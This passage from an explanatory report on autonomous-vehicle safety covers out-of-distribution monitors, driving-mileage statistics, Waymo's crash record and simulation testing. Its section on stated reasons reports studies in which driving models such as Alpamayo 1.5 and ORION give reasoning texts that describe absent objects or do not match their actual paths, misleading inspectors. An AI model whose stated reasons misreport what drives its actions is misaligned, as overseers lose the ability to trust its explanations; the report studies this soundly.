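d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

for each new scene. A large d means that the scene is far from what the network knows, allowing for how much each value normally varies. This fails if the network ignores whatever is new about the scene, because z then hardly changes.

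A third approach trains a network to compress images and rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar scenes well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. But an oddly painted building can produce a bigger error than a small child in the road, even though the building doesn't matter to the driving.

All of these methods need an alarm threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to set one with a guarantee. Engineers calculate the monitor's score for n ordinary scenes, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Then

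P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 scenes and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, and a new ordinary scene will exceed it at most 1 per cent of the time. This limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many dangerous scenes the monitor will catch.

Engineers can use the same calculation to set a margin around another car's predicted position, so that the true position falls inside it at least 99 per cent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the new scene is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A street with a fallen power line after a storm violates that assumption if the earlier scenes all came from ordinary days. Even when the assumption holds, the 99 per cent is an average over all scenes. If one scene in 1,000 involves an emergency vehicle, the true position could fall outside the margin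 in every such scene without breaking the guarantee.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, whose images were unfamiliar to a model trained on real-world recordings. On an empty suburban road, it failed to finish the route in all four trials. Its reasoning text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and gave no sign that the model was operating outside what it had learned.

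A change in the stated reasoning may still be a useful signal. According to Yu and colleagues, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, and found that its path moved 5.3 times as far when the disturbance also changed its stated reasoning as when the reasoning stayed the same.

### Whether stated reasons count as evidence

A driving model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" before it slows down appears to give an inspector an explanation that its parameters can't. The text is evidence about the decision only if the pedestrian is there and the planned path depends on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features without the path explicitly depending on the text. In those designs, the explanation may be a rationalisation.

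Yu and colleagues examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each consisting of a reasoning text and a path, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the texts unreliable, mostly because the text relied on something the images did not support, such as a car "ahead" that was in the next lane. Reasons for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable texts, the path contradicted the stated manoeuvre or failed to carry it out. They chose the scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

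The contradictions had some value as a warning. Seven of the 26 paths that contradicted their text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A monitor that detected every contradiction without error would therefore have raised 26 alarms to catch seven of the nine unsafe paths. The automatic monitors that Yu and colleagues built were less accurate, and humans had already removed the unreliable texts, which nobody could do while the car was moving.

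Agreement doesn't show that the text influenced the path, since both could follow from the same image. To find out, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that models had written and let them produce a new path from it. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, because any change of words can move the path slightly. These are the average shifts in metres on one set of real-world recordings, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison:

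| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Rewrite the stated decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA reacted more to losing its text than to a change in the text's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning, but less than a fifth as much as it did to blanked cameras. That comparison is harsh, because a car that followed "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" might move only a metre or so, and 0.64 metres would then be a substantial response.

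Their other result looks worse for Alpamayo 1.5. In the 155 scenes where its unedited text included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times, about what chance would give. On the same recordings, AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text in 66 of 74 scenes. Part of Alpamayo's poor score may come from judging the move by the side on which the path ended. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right, and Yu and colleagues found that their monitors worked better when they measured paths relative to the lane.

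Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. On an empty simulated street, they replaced its reasoning with text about a car in the way, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. On the suburban road where it had got stuck, the model reached the end in every trial when given text telling it to accelerate. They warn that the unfamiliar simulator probably weakened the model's vision and so exaggerated the text's influence.

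In these tests, the actions of the model ORION matched its text more closely than either Alpamayo model's did. Yet shuffling the words of a text that made it brake had almost no effect on the braking, and repeating the single word "depicts" made it slow down nearly twice as much as the original text. An inspector who only compared ORION's stated reasons with its driving would have been misled.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which objects in a scene affect the vehicle. A green light overhead affects it, a pedestrian at the kerb might soon, and a parked car off to the side does not. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at predicting the right path when the scene changed.

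The results for Alpamayo 1.5 suggest that its text influences its driving without fully explaining it. That influence can do harm, since the model can brake for a speed bump that exists only in its text. A mismatch between text and path is a reasonable trigger for a closer check, but a plausible reason in a crash log shouldn't count as proof of why the vehicle acted as it did.

### What developers disclose

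If neither a proof nor the model's own account can vouch for a large policy, more depends on independent checks around it. Five prominent developers have disclosed quite different things:

| Developer | What it has disclosed | What outsiders would need in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A separate layer tests each path and can block it | How often the layer and the planner make the same mistake |
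| Mobileye | The RSS rules, and a proposal for two independent sensing systems | The values in its vehicles, and how often both systems miss the same object |
| Nvidia | The weights of Alpamayo 1.5 and a simulator to run it in | What checks the path in a finished car that uses the model |
| Wayve | LINGO-2, a model that can comment on its own driving | Whether a separate component can reject the path |
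| Tesla | A claim that its Full Self-Driving software is up to 10 times safer than human drivers | What checks the network's output when nobody is supervising |

Nvidia's disclosure is the easiest to test, and the experiments on Alpamayo were possible only because outsiders could run the model. But they tested it without the checks a carmaker might add, which could be good or poor. Waymo's description is the most directly relevant to the safety of a driverless vehicle, but outsiders must rely on the company's account of how well the layer works.

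Tesla's claim concerns results rather than design. A version of the software runs the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Former employees who trained the software told Reuters that it still struggled with basic manoeuvres. The legal scholar Smith said no public information suggested Tesla was close to operating safely without a driver in the wide range of conditions such a vehicle would need to handle. Tesla did not respond to requests for comment.

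### The argument over end-to-end systems

Modular systems also rely on learned perception, and nobody can define "every image of a pedestrian" for them either. Ghalan and colleagues report that supporters of end-to-end training argue such systems are easier to scale and less prone to errors that build up between modules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told a UN working group in a paper dated 2 October 2026 that end-to-end systems also respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps.

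The same paper lists concerns that the system's decisions are opaque, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. The Tempe investigation shows why the last concern matters. Investigators traced part of the failure to the way Uber's software handled changes in an object's classification, and Uber could then correct that fault. A pure end-to-end system may have no classification to look up. Engineers can retrain the network on the scene, but they then have to check that its behaviour hasn't become worse elsewhere. Designs that keep readable intermediate outputs avoid some of this difficulty, provided the path really depends on them.

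ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, deals with the development process. Developers have to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and set and check requirements for the training and test data. They also have to test the component against its requirements, monitor it in service and argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification leaves them to decide how much evidence is enough. Ghalan and colleagues see a tension between such standards and end-to-end policies, because the standards depend on developers being able to list the ways a component may fail, and the best-performing policies are the hardest to analyse this way.

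Japan suggested that the working group first identify the issues that end-to-end systems raise, then discuss them, including whether such systems need their own requirements, and finally amend the UN rules accordingly. It did not propose specific technical requirements. The group's timetable calls for draft amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

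## How many miles it takes to show that a rare harm is rare

Nobody can prove that a large driving policy is safe, so its record on the road is the most direct evidence available. That record soon becomes informative about common harms such as dented bumpers, but deaths are much rarer. In 2013, Americans drove about 92 million miles for each traffic death, so a fleet could go for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

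### What a clean record shows

Suppose a harm occurs at an average rate of R per mile, and the risk in one mile doesn't depend on what happened in the others. The chance of driving n miles without any harm is then e^(−Rn). To claim that a fleet's rate is below R, a developer has to show that a fleet with a rate of R would probably not have had such a clean record. If C is the required confidence, the chance of that record must be no more than 1 − C. The shortest distance that satisfies this is

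n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between harms for human drivers without a single harm. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate a distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

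The number of miles needed depends on the benchmark. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 250 million miles, and at the 1994 rate of 1.73, it would need 173 million. National rates also include rural roads and freeways, where robotaxis have done little of their driving. For a closer match, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. Human-driven vehicles there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a lower rate. This benchmark counts vehicle involvements rather than deaths, so a collision between two cars that kills one person counts twice.

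### Harder questions than a clean record

A single death breaks the clean record. At the 2013 rate, a fleet with one death would need 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that it is safer than human drivers if its true rate is 20 per cent lower. All the distances below are for 95 per cent confidence:

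| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Safer than humans, if truly 20 per cent safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of events, and measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events. The 11 billion miles in the last row give a fleet that is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, that chance falls to 50 per cent.

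Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as accelerated testing. Google had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, going by the totals in Waymo (2026) and on the company's safety page. Even at that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. But large improvements are much easier to detect. If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would usually be enough to show that the fleet was safer.

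### Waymo's record

For injuries, Waymo has already driven far enough. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with police records of human driving, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers. One of those papers covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The IIHS study covers a shorter period but comes from outside the company:

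| | Waymo's figures to June 2026 | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates | Police-reported crashes in the surrounding urban areas |
| Place and road type | No freeways; extra weight for districts where Waymo drives most | No freeways; no weighting within each area |
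| Unreported crashes | Human injury rate raised, assuming 32 per cent go unreported | Waymo crashes left out if a reasonable person would not have reported them |
| Main result | 82 per cent fewer injury crashes | 68 per cent fewer crashes of any severity |
| 95 per cent interval | About 79 to 85 per cent | 60 to 75 per cent |
| More serious outcomes | 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about 85 to 99) | 81 per cent fewer crashes with non-fatal injury (68 to 89) |

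The intervals for Waymo's figures are approximate. They are based on the crash counts implied by its percentages and treat the human benchmark as exact. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the implied counts are three observed and 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator. After removing duplicates, crashes on private property and other irrelevant reports, they had 736 incidents involving several companies. They read each description and judged that 159 of the incidents might have been worth reporting to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles were involved in 64 of these. The judgements are subjective and some descriptions were heavily redacted, but counting every "maybe" worked against Waymo. The study is a preprint, and it still relies on the mileage that Waymo publishes.

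Results varied widely around the overall figure. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, although the Austin figure rests on just two crashes. For cyclists, the rate was 1.19 times the human one, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to support any conclusion. Waymo's much larger record shows 86 per cent fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

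The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the number of miles. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90 per cent lower than its human benchmark of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for the San Francisco urban area at only 1.27, or about 1.87 after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate is 64 per cent lower than that corrected figure. The benchmarks probably differ mostly because the urban area includes Oakland and quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's weighting is sensible, and its cars do better on either benchmark, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the weighting.

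Neither comparison shows that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics attribute much of the difference to braking technology. Empty vehicles also lower the injury rate, since there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside.

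No comparable figures exist for Waymo's American rivals. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes, none of them recorded as driverless, but its crash rate cannot be calculated without mileage. The same is true of Tesla's robotaxis, and the miles that Tesla customers drive while supervising the system cannot substitute for driverless miles.

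### Whether anyone can judge deaths yet

The published data do not yet show whether Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but at the human rate in the same areas, only 1.1 would be expected over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes about one time in three.

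At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo would pass a 95 per cent test with one such crash but fail with two, whoever was to blame. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its results, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate them.

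The combined figure is still encouraging because, if it contains three crashes, at most three were fatal, which is half the number expected from human drivers. The true number could be higher, since Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not obtained the police report. Waymo's vehicles are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but one or two crashes could change the statistical conclusion.

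### When the software or the city changes

All these calculations assume that R stays constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose Waymo releases a new version and drives it for four weeks, or about 15 million miles, without a death. Counting only those miles, the zero-event formula gives an upper limit of about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the 2013 human rate. Engineers will replace the version before it has driven enough miles to demonstrate its safety.

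Miles driven on the old software count in full only if the new version is no more dangerous. If a developer can defend only a weaker claim, for example that an update has at most doubled the risk, the old miles still support an upper limit on the rate of harm, but one twice as high. The evidence for such a claim has to come from something other than the old miles, such as rerunning past scenes on the new software. Reruns can show that old faults have not returned, but they may miss a new fault that appears only in a scene nobody recorded.

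Another approach is to treat the driving record as evidence about the developer's process for approving software. Waymo argues that good results on the road build confidence in the framework it uses to approve each release. Teoh and colleagues also see a consistent pattern, since earlier studies found crash rates 64 and 55 per cent below the human rate. But it takes many releases to show that a process is reliable. By the same reasoning as for miles, 20 good releases in a row show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 14 per cent of releases are bad.

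Cumulative figures can also hide a bad release. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled in its latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. A regulator therefore needs the results for each version as well as the total, even though each version's numbers will be small.

New cities raise a similar problem, because the vehicle meets a different mix of situations. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has appreciable snowfall, so even a billion more miles there would provide no evidence about driving in snow. The results also leave out freeways, where speeds are higher. Miles driven elsewhere are good evidence for a new city to the extent that its streets, weather and road users resemble those the fleet has already encountered. A developer can divide its record by condition and check whether the rate of harm has stayed low in the conditions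 that will be common in the new city. IIHS warns that its results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

### Common faults and a long list of rare ones

Developers expect their vehicles to become safer as they fix whatever goes wrong. The safety researcher Koopman argues that this may not work if the risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from a huge number of hazards that are each extremely rare. Two imaginary fleets with the same overall rate show the difference:

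| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each type | One per million miles | One per 10 billion miles |
| Total rate | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| Hazardous events in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types that have appeared | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Rate left after fixing each type seen | Almost zero | 99.9 per cent of the original |

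In the first fleet, each hazard appears about ten times in 10 million miles, and engineers can fix them all. In the second, nearly every event comes from a new type of hazard. After 271 million miles, fewer than 3 per cent of the hazard types would have appeared, and half would still be unseen after almost 7 billion miles. This assumes that every fix works perfectly and creates no new hazard.

One fix can, however, cover many related hazards. A model retrained after misjudging a person in a dinosaur costume may also get better at recognising people in other costumes. If each fix in the second fleet removed 100 types of hazard instead of one, the same 100 fixes would lower the total rate by about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, which would still leave most of the risk.

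Developers can estimate which fleet theirs resembles by checking how often incidents repeat. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the share of events whose type has occurred only once roughly equals the share of the total event rate that comes from types not yet seen. If 90 of 100 events are one-offs, about 90 per cent of the risk comes from hazards not yet seen. The result depends on how finely engineers sort the events, since every incident is unique when described in enough detail. NHTSA objected to this kind of sorting in July 2026, when it refused to treat emergency scenes as "edge cases".

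A heavy tail does not make the overall crash rate harder to measure. The two fleets start out equally dangerous, and it would take the same number of miles to show this. They differ in how much their developers can learn from each event, and in how well a record from one city predicts performance in the next, which may have different rare hazards.

### Who bears the risk, and harm without a crash

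A fleet can lower the average injury rate while making some people less safe. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers would injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists, and an ADS would injure 20 occupants and 15 cyclists. Total injuries fall by 65 per cent, but injuries to cyclists, who may never have chosen to use a robotaxi, rise by 50 per cent. Waymo's figures show no such increase, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. An authority can detect an increase like this only if the developer breaks down its results by type of road user, and a reliable answer takes more miles for each smaller group.

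Rates per mile also don't show how far people and vehicles travel. A robotaxi drives empty between passengers, and cheap rides may replace walking or public transport. Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people in the vehicles. If a fleet halves the injury rate per mile but doubles the miles driven, the number of injuries stays the same.

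Crash rates leave out some failures. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, for example, that mile still counts as safe. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. If a robotaxi brakes without reason and two cars behind it collide while avoiding it, that crash does not count. Police data also leave out vehicles that were not in the collision, so the comparison is fair, but it misses part of the harm. According to Infobae, Koopman warned that companies' safety dashboards can understate traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual cases.

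## Searching for rare failures in simulation and staged tests

A fleet may drive for years before a child runs out from behind a van just as one of its vehicles approaches. Engineers can stage this event in simulation, or with a mannequin on a closed track, and repeat it for every new software version. Such tests expose failures far sooner than road mileage does, but it is much harder to estimate from them how often the failures would happen on real streets.

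### From a street scene to a set of numbers

Scenario-based testing begins with a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". Engineers choose the quantities that define the situation and give each a range. This is called a logical scenario. Picking one value from each range gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, describes a cut-in by the gap between the two cars, their speeds and the sideways speed of the car changing lanes.

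Anything the numbers leave out has to be assumed, in this case that the car cutting in never brakes. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) measured the effect of such assumptions in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. They simulated scenes from German motorways twice, once with the motion that drones had recorded and once with a simplified version. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so they ran each scene at ten following distances, from 2 seconds behind the car ahead down to 0.2 seconds.

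The UN-style description treats the braking of the car ahead as a steady average deceleration, which often hid failures that the recorded braking caused. A car that brakes gently and then hard can have the same average as one that brakes evenly, but it leaves the driver behind less time to respond to the hard part. Descriptions that used more quantities generally came closer to the recorded scenes, but each extra quantity multiplies the number of tests. Ten values for each of four quantities give 10,000 combinations, and ten values for each of ten quantities give 10 billion.

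### What a catalogue leaves out

Developers therefore test a selection of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo built its set before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The team listed combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features, then removed those that could not lead to a conflict or lay outside the operational design domain. It checked the list against crash databases and recordings of near-crashes, which also supplied realistic speeds and accelerations.

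Engineers then added hazards they expected in a dense city. Waymo's test vehicles came across groups of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so the engineers staged tests in which people broke out of a crowd into the road. They also staged a test in which a person jumped from the back of a double-parked truck.

The collection grew to more than 13,000 scenarios, about half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo compared it with 419 events from road testing in which a test driver took over from the ADS and simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have occurred. The collection had no matching scenario for 106 of these events, or 25 per cent. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

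Waymo added the missing cases. But the events came from ordinary test driving, so the 25 per cent is a rough estimate of the share of such conflicts that the original catalogue would have missed on the same streets. If the risk has a heavy tail, many situations will still be missing no matter how many cases are added.

Waymo also did not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so nobody can convert the pass rate into a crash rate. An ADS that fails 1 per cent of the scenarios might be failing in situations that arise every week or once a century. Kusano and colleagues say that the tests were never meant to estimate a crash rate.

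### Counting a one-in-a-million failure

To estimate a frequency, engineers need p(x), the probability of each concrete scenario x in ordinary traffic. The simplest method draws scenarios according to p, runs them and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is P, the relative error after n runs is about

1 / √(n·P)

With P = 10⁻⁶, reducing the error to 10 per cent requires 10⁸ runs. At 20 seconds each, these runs amount to 63 years of driving. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would finish them in a little over two days, but the runs would cover only one logical scenario and one version of the software.

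Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. It draws scenarios from another distribution, q, which favours dangerous ones, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

estimate of P = (1/n) Σ fail(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here fail(x_i) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ADS fails only when the car ahead makes a particular kind of violent stop, which happens in one run in a million. Engineers choose q so that the stop happens in half the runs. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, and since half the runs fail, the estimate is about 10⁻⁶. A hundred runs now give the 10 per cent error that previously took 100 million runs.

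The weighted estimate can be badly wrong when q makes one kind of failure too rare. Suppose the ADS also fails when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, which also happens in one run in a million. The engineers did not expect this, and under q it happens in only one run in 100 million. The true failure probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 10,000 runs the pedestrian will almost certainly never appear, so the estimate will be about half the true value, with an apparent error of only 1 per cent. If she appears once, that run has a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to 0.01, which is 5,000 times too high. The formula is correct on average over many sets of runs, but this is little help to an engineer who has only one set.

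The result also depends on p. If violent stops are twice as common as in the traffic data, the estimate will be half what it should be, and adding more runs won't correct it. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few violent stops, so p is least certain for the events that matter most. De Gelder and Op den Camp add that estimates of p generally become less accurate as the number of quantities grows.

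### Letting a program look for the crash

Engineers can find and fix a fault without knowing how often it occurs. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program tries to make the ADS crash in simulation by choosing disturbances at each moment, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the noise in a sensor reading. The program gets a large reward for causing a collision and loses more points for less probable disturbances. Because the penalties are logarithms of probabilities, adding them corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash scores highest. Koren, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a car approaching a crosswalk.

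The probability of the most likely crash can be far lower than the total risk of a crash. It might be one in a billion, while a million slightly different sequences, each nearly as likely, bring the total close to one in 1,000. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) uses automated searches for failures to improve a learned driving policy. This is a sensible use of the searches, but a scenario the policy has trained on is no longer an independent test.

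Feng and colleagues combined searching for crashes with estimating how often they happen in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at the moments when these could cause a crash, then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. At most moments in traffic, nothing a nearby driver does will lead to a crash, so they removed those moments from the training data. They tested a real vehicle on physical tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. The accuracy of the estimated crash rate still depends on the accuracy of the model of ordinary human driving used to calculate the weights.

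Later work has tried to make the search more efficient. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. Collisions are too rare for a learning program to learn much from them, so *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a risk field, a continuous measure of danger that gives the program useful feedback from near misses too.

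Generative world models can supply scenes that nobody has recorded. These neural networks learn from driving recordings to generate what a vehicle's cameras would show next. Wayve's GAIA-2, from 2025, produces video for several cameras at once and lets engineers specify the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. If the next images depend on what the vehicle does, engineers can have an ADS drive through the generated scene and see the results of its decisions.

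Testing in generated worlds is a promising way to find failures, but somebody has to check each one. An error in the generated world may have caused the crash, for example if a cyclist vanished behind a van and never came out. Estimating how often failures occur is much harder. How often the model produces a fallen tree depends on its training recordings and on what the engineers request, so both p and q are hard to establish. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that the internal variables of an earlier type of generative network have no physical meaning, and that developers still have to check whether they suit the test.

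### Whether the simulator behaves like the road

Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeated about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the vehicle could safely hit. According to Kusano and colleagues, the simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most cases, the simulated vehicle also had to be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, which would usually mean it had braked no earlier.

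Both criteria lean towards caution, but they do not rule out errors. If the simulator predicted five collisions that did not happen on the track and missed five that did, the totals would still match. The method also works only with soft targets, so it could not check a simulated crash with a car running a red light. Running the same software through the full set about ten times changed the collision score by no more than about 1.5 per cent. This shows that the simulator's results are repeatable, but they could still be wrong in the same way each time.

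Simple simulators often give the planner a perfect list of objects. This would have hidden the fault behind the Tempe crash, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Waymo mostly replays sensor data recorded on a track, including the noise, and generates artificial data for scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as conflicts with light rail. Replay is most accurate close to the path the recording vehicle took. If the new software swerves off that path, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have detected from a position the vehicle never occupied.

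Recorded road users raise a similar problem because they can't react. If the ADS brakes earlier than the original vehicle did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Developers can replace recorded drivers with simulated ones that respond, but if those drivers braked for every bad merge, they would hide a fault in the ADS. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts only to the rear of its vehicle, and its tests do not estimate whether an emergency stop or swerve would cause a second crash.

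Under UN guidelines from 2022, an assessor judges a simulation's credibility on five properties: what it can represent, how closely it matches reality, whether its data and code are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the particular test. Guidance drafted for the new UN regulation on driverless systems also covers simulation credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A summary on the same site says the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that an assessor's own virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. SAE proposed that assessors could request extra scenarios or variations, and that their confirmatory tests should check the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing.

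The UN working group has not finished this work. In a paper dated 1 October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission listed testing items that the first version of the rules had not addressed and others that needed further consideration, including the generation of evidence and "safety case suitability testing". In September, the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If developers shared the unexpected scenarios they found, other companies could use them as tests, although each would still have to adapt them to its own vehicles and streets.

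### A careful driver as the yardstick

Some simulated collisions would be unavoidable for any driver, so testers need a way to decide which ones an ADS should avoid. Regulation 157 forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and uses a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a careful human driver, to determine which are preventable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that the regulation introduces two such models, one based on reaction time.

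In de Gelder and Op den Camp's version of that model, the driver starts to brake 0.6 seconds after the time to collision falls below two seconds, and the braking builds up steadily to 7.59 metres per second squared. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower. Ignoring the slight slowdown when the driver lifts off the accelerator, the modelled driver avoids it with about 4.5 metres to spare, so an ADS that hit it would fail. If the car cuts in 40 metres ahead and is 20 metres per second slower, the time to collision is also two seconds, but the modelled driver hits it at about 8 metres per second, so an ADS that hit it would be excused.

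The choice of model can change the verdict completely. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran four models through the same recorded scenes:

| Reference model | When it brakes | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Collisions in 4,820 runs with a braking car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 threshold | 0.35 seconds after time to collision falls below a limit that depends on speed | 349 | 2,202 |
| Regulation 157 careful driver | 0.6 seconds after time to collision falls below two seconds | 538 | 1,303 |
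| RSS | As soon as the gap is unsafe both lengthwise and sideways | 266 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model | Early and gently | 387 | 15 |

Many runs started with the cars dangerously close, so these are not realistic crash rates. They still differ widely between the four models, even though all four are meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver. In the runs with a braking car ahead, the careful driver crashed in 27 per cent and RSS in about 0.1 per cent. The first two models do badly in these runs because they ignore the other car's deceleration and so brake too late. The fuzzy model slows comfortably early on to avoid harsh braking later, according to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023).

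Waymo's model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds, and Waymo sets a stricter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, although a real driver would have to pick one without knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the road user who had to respond with the model reduced the serious injury risk by 84 per cent.

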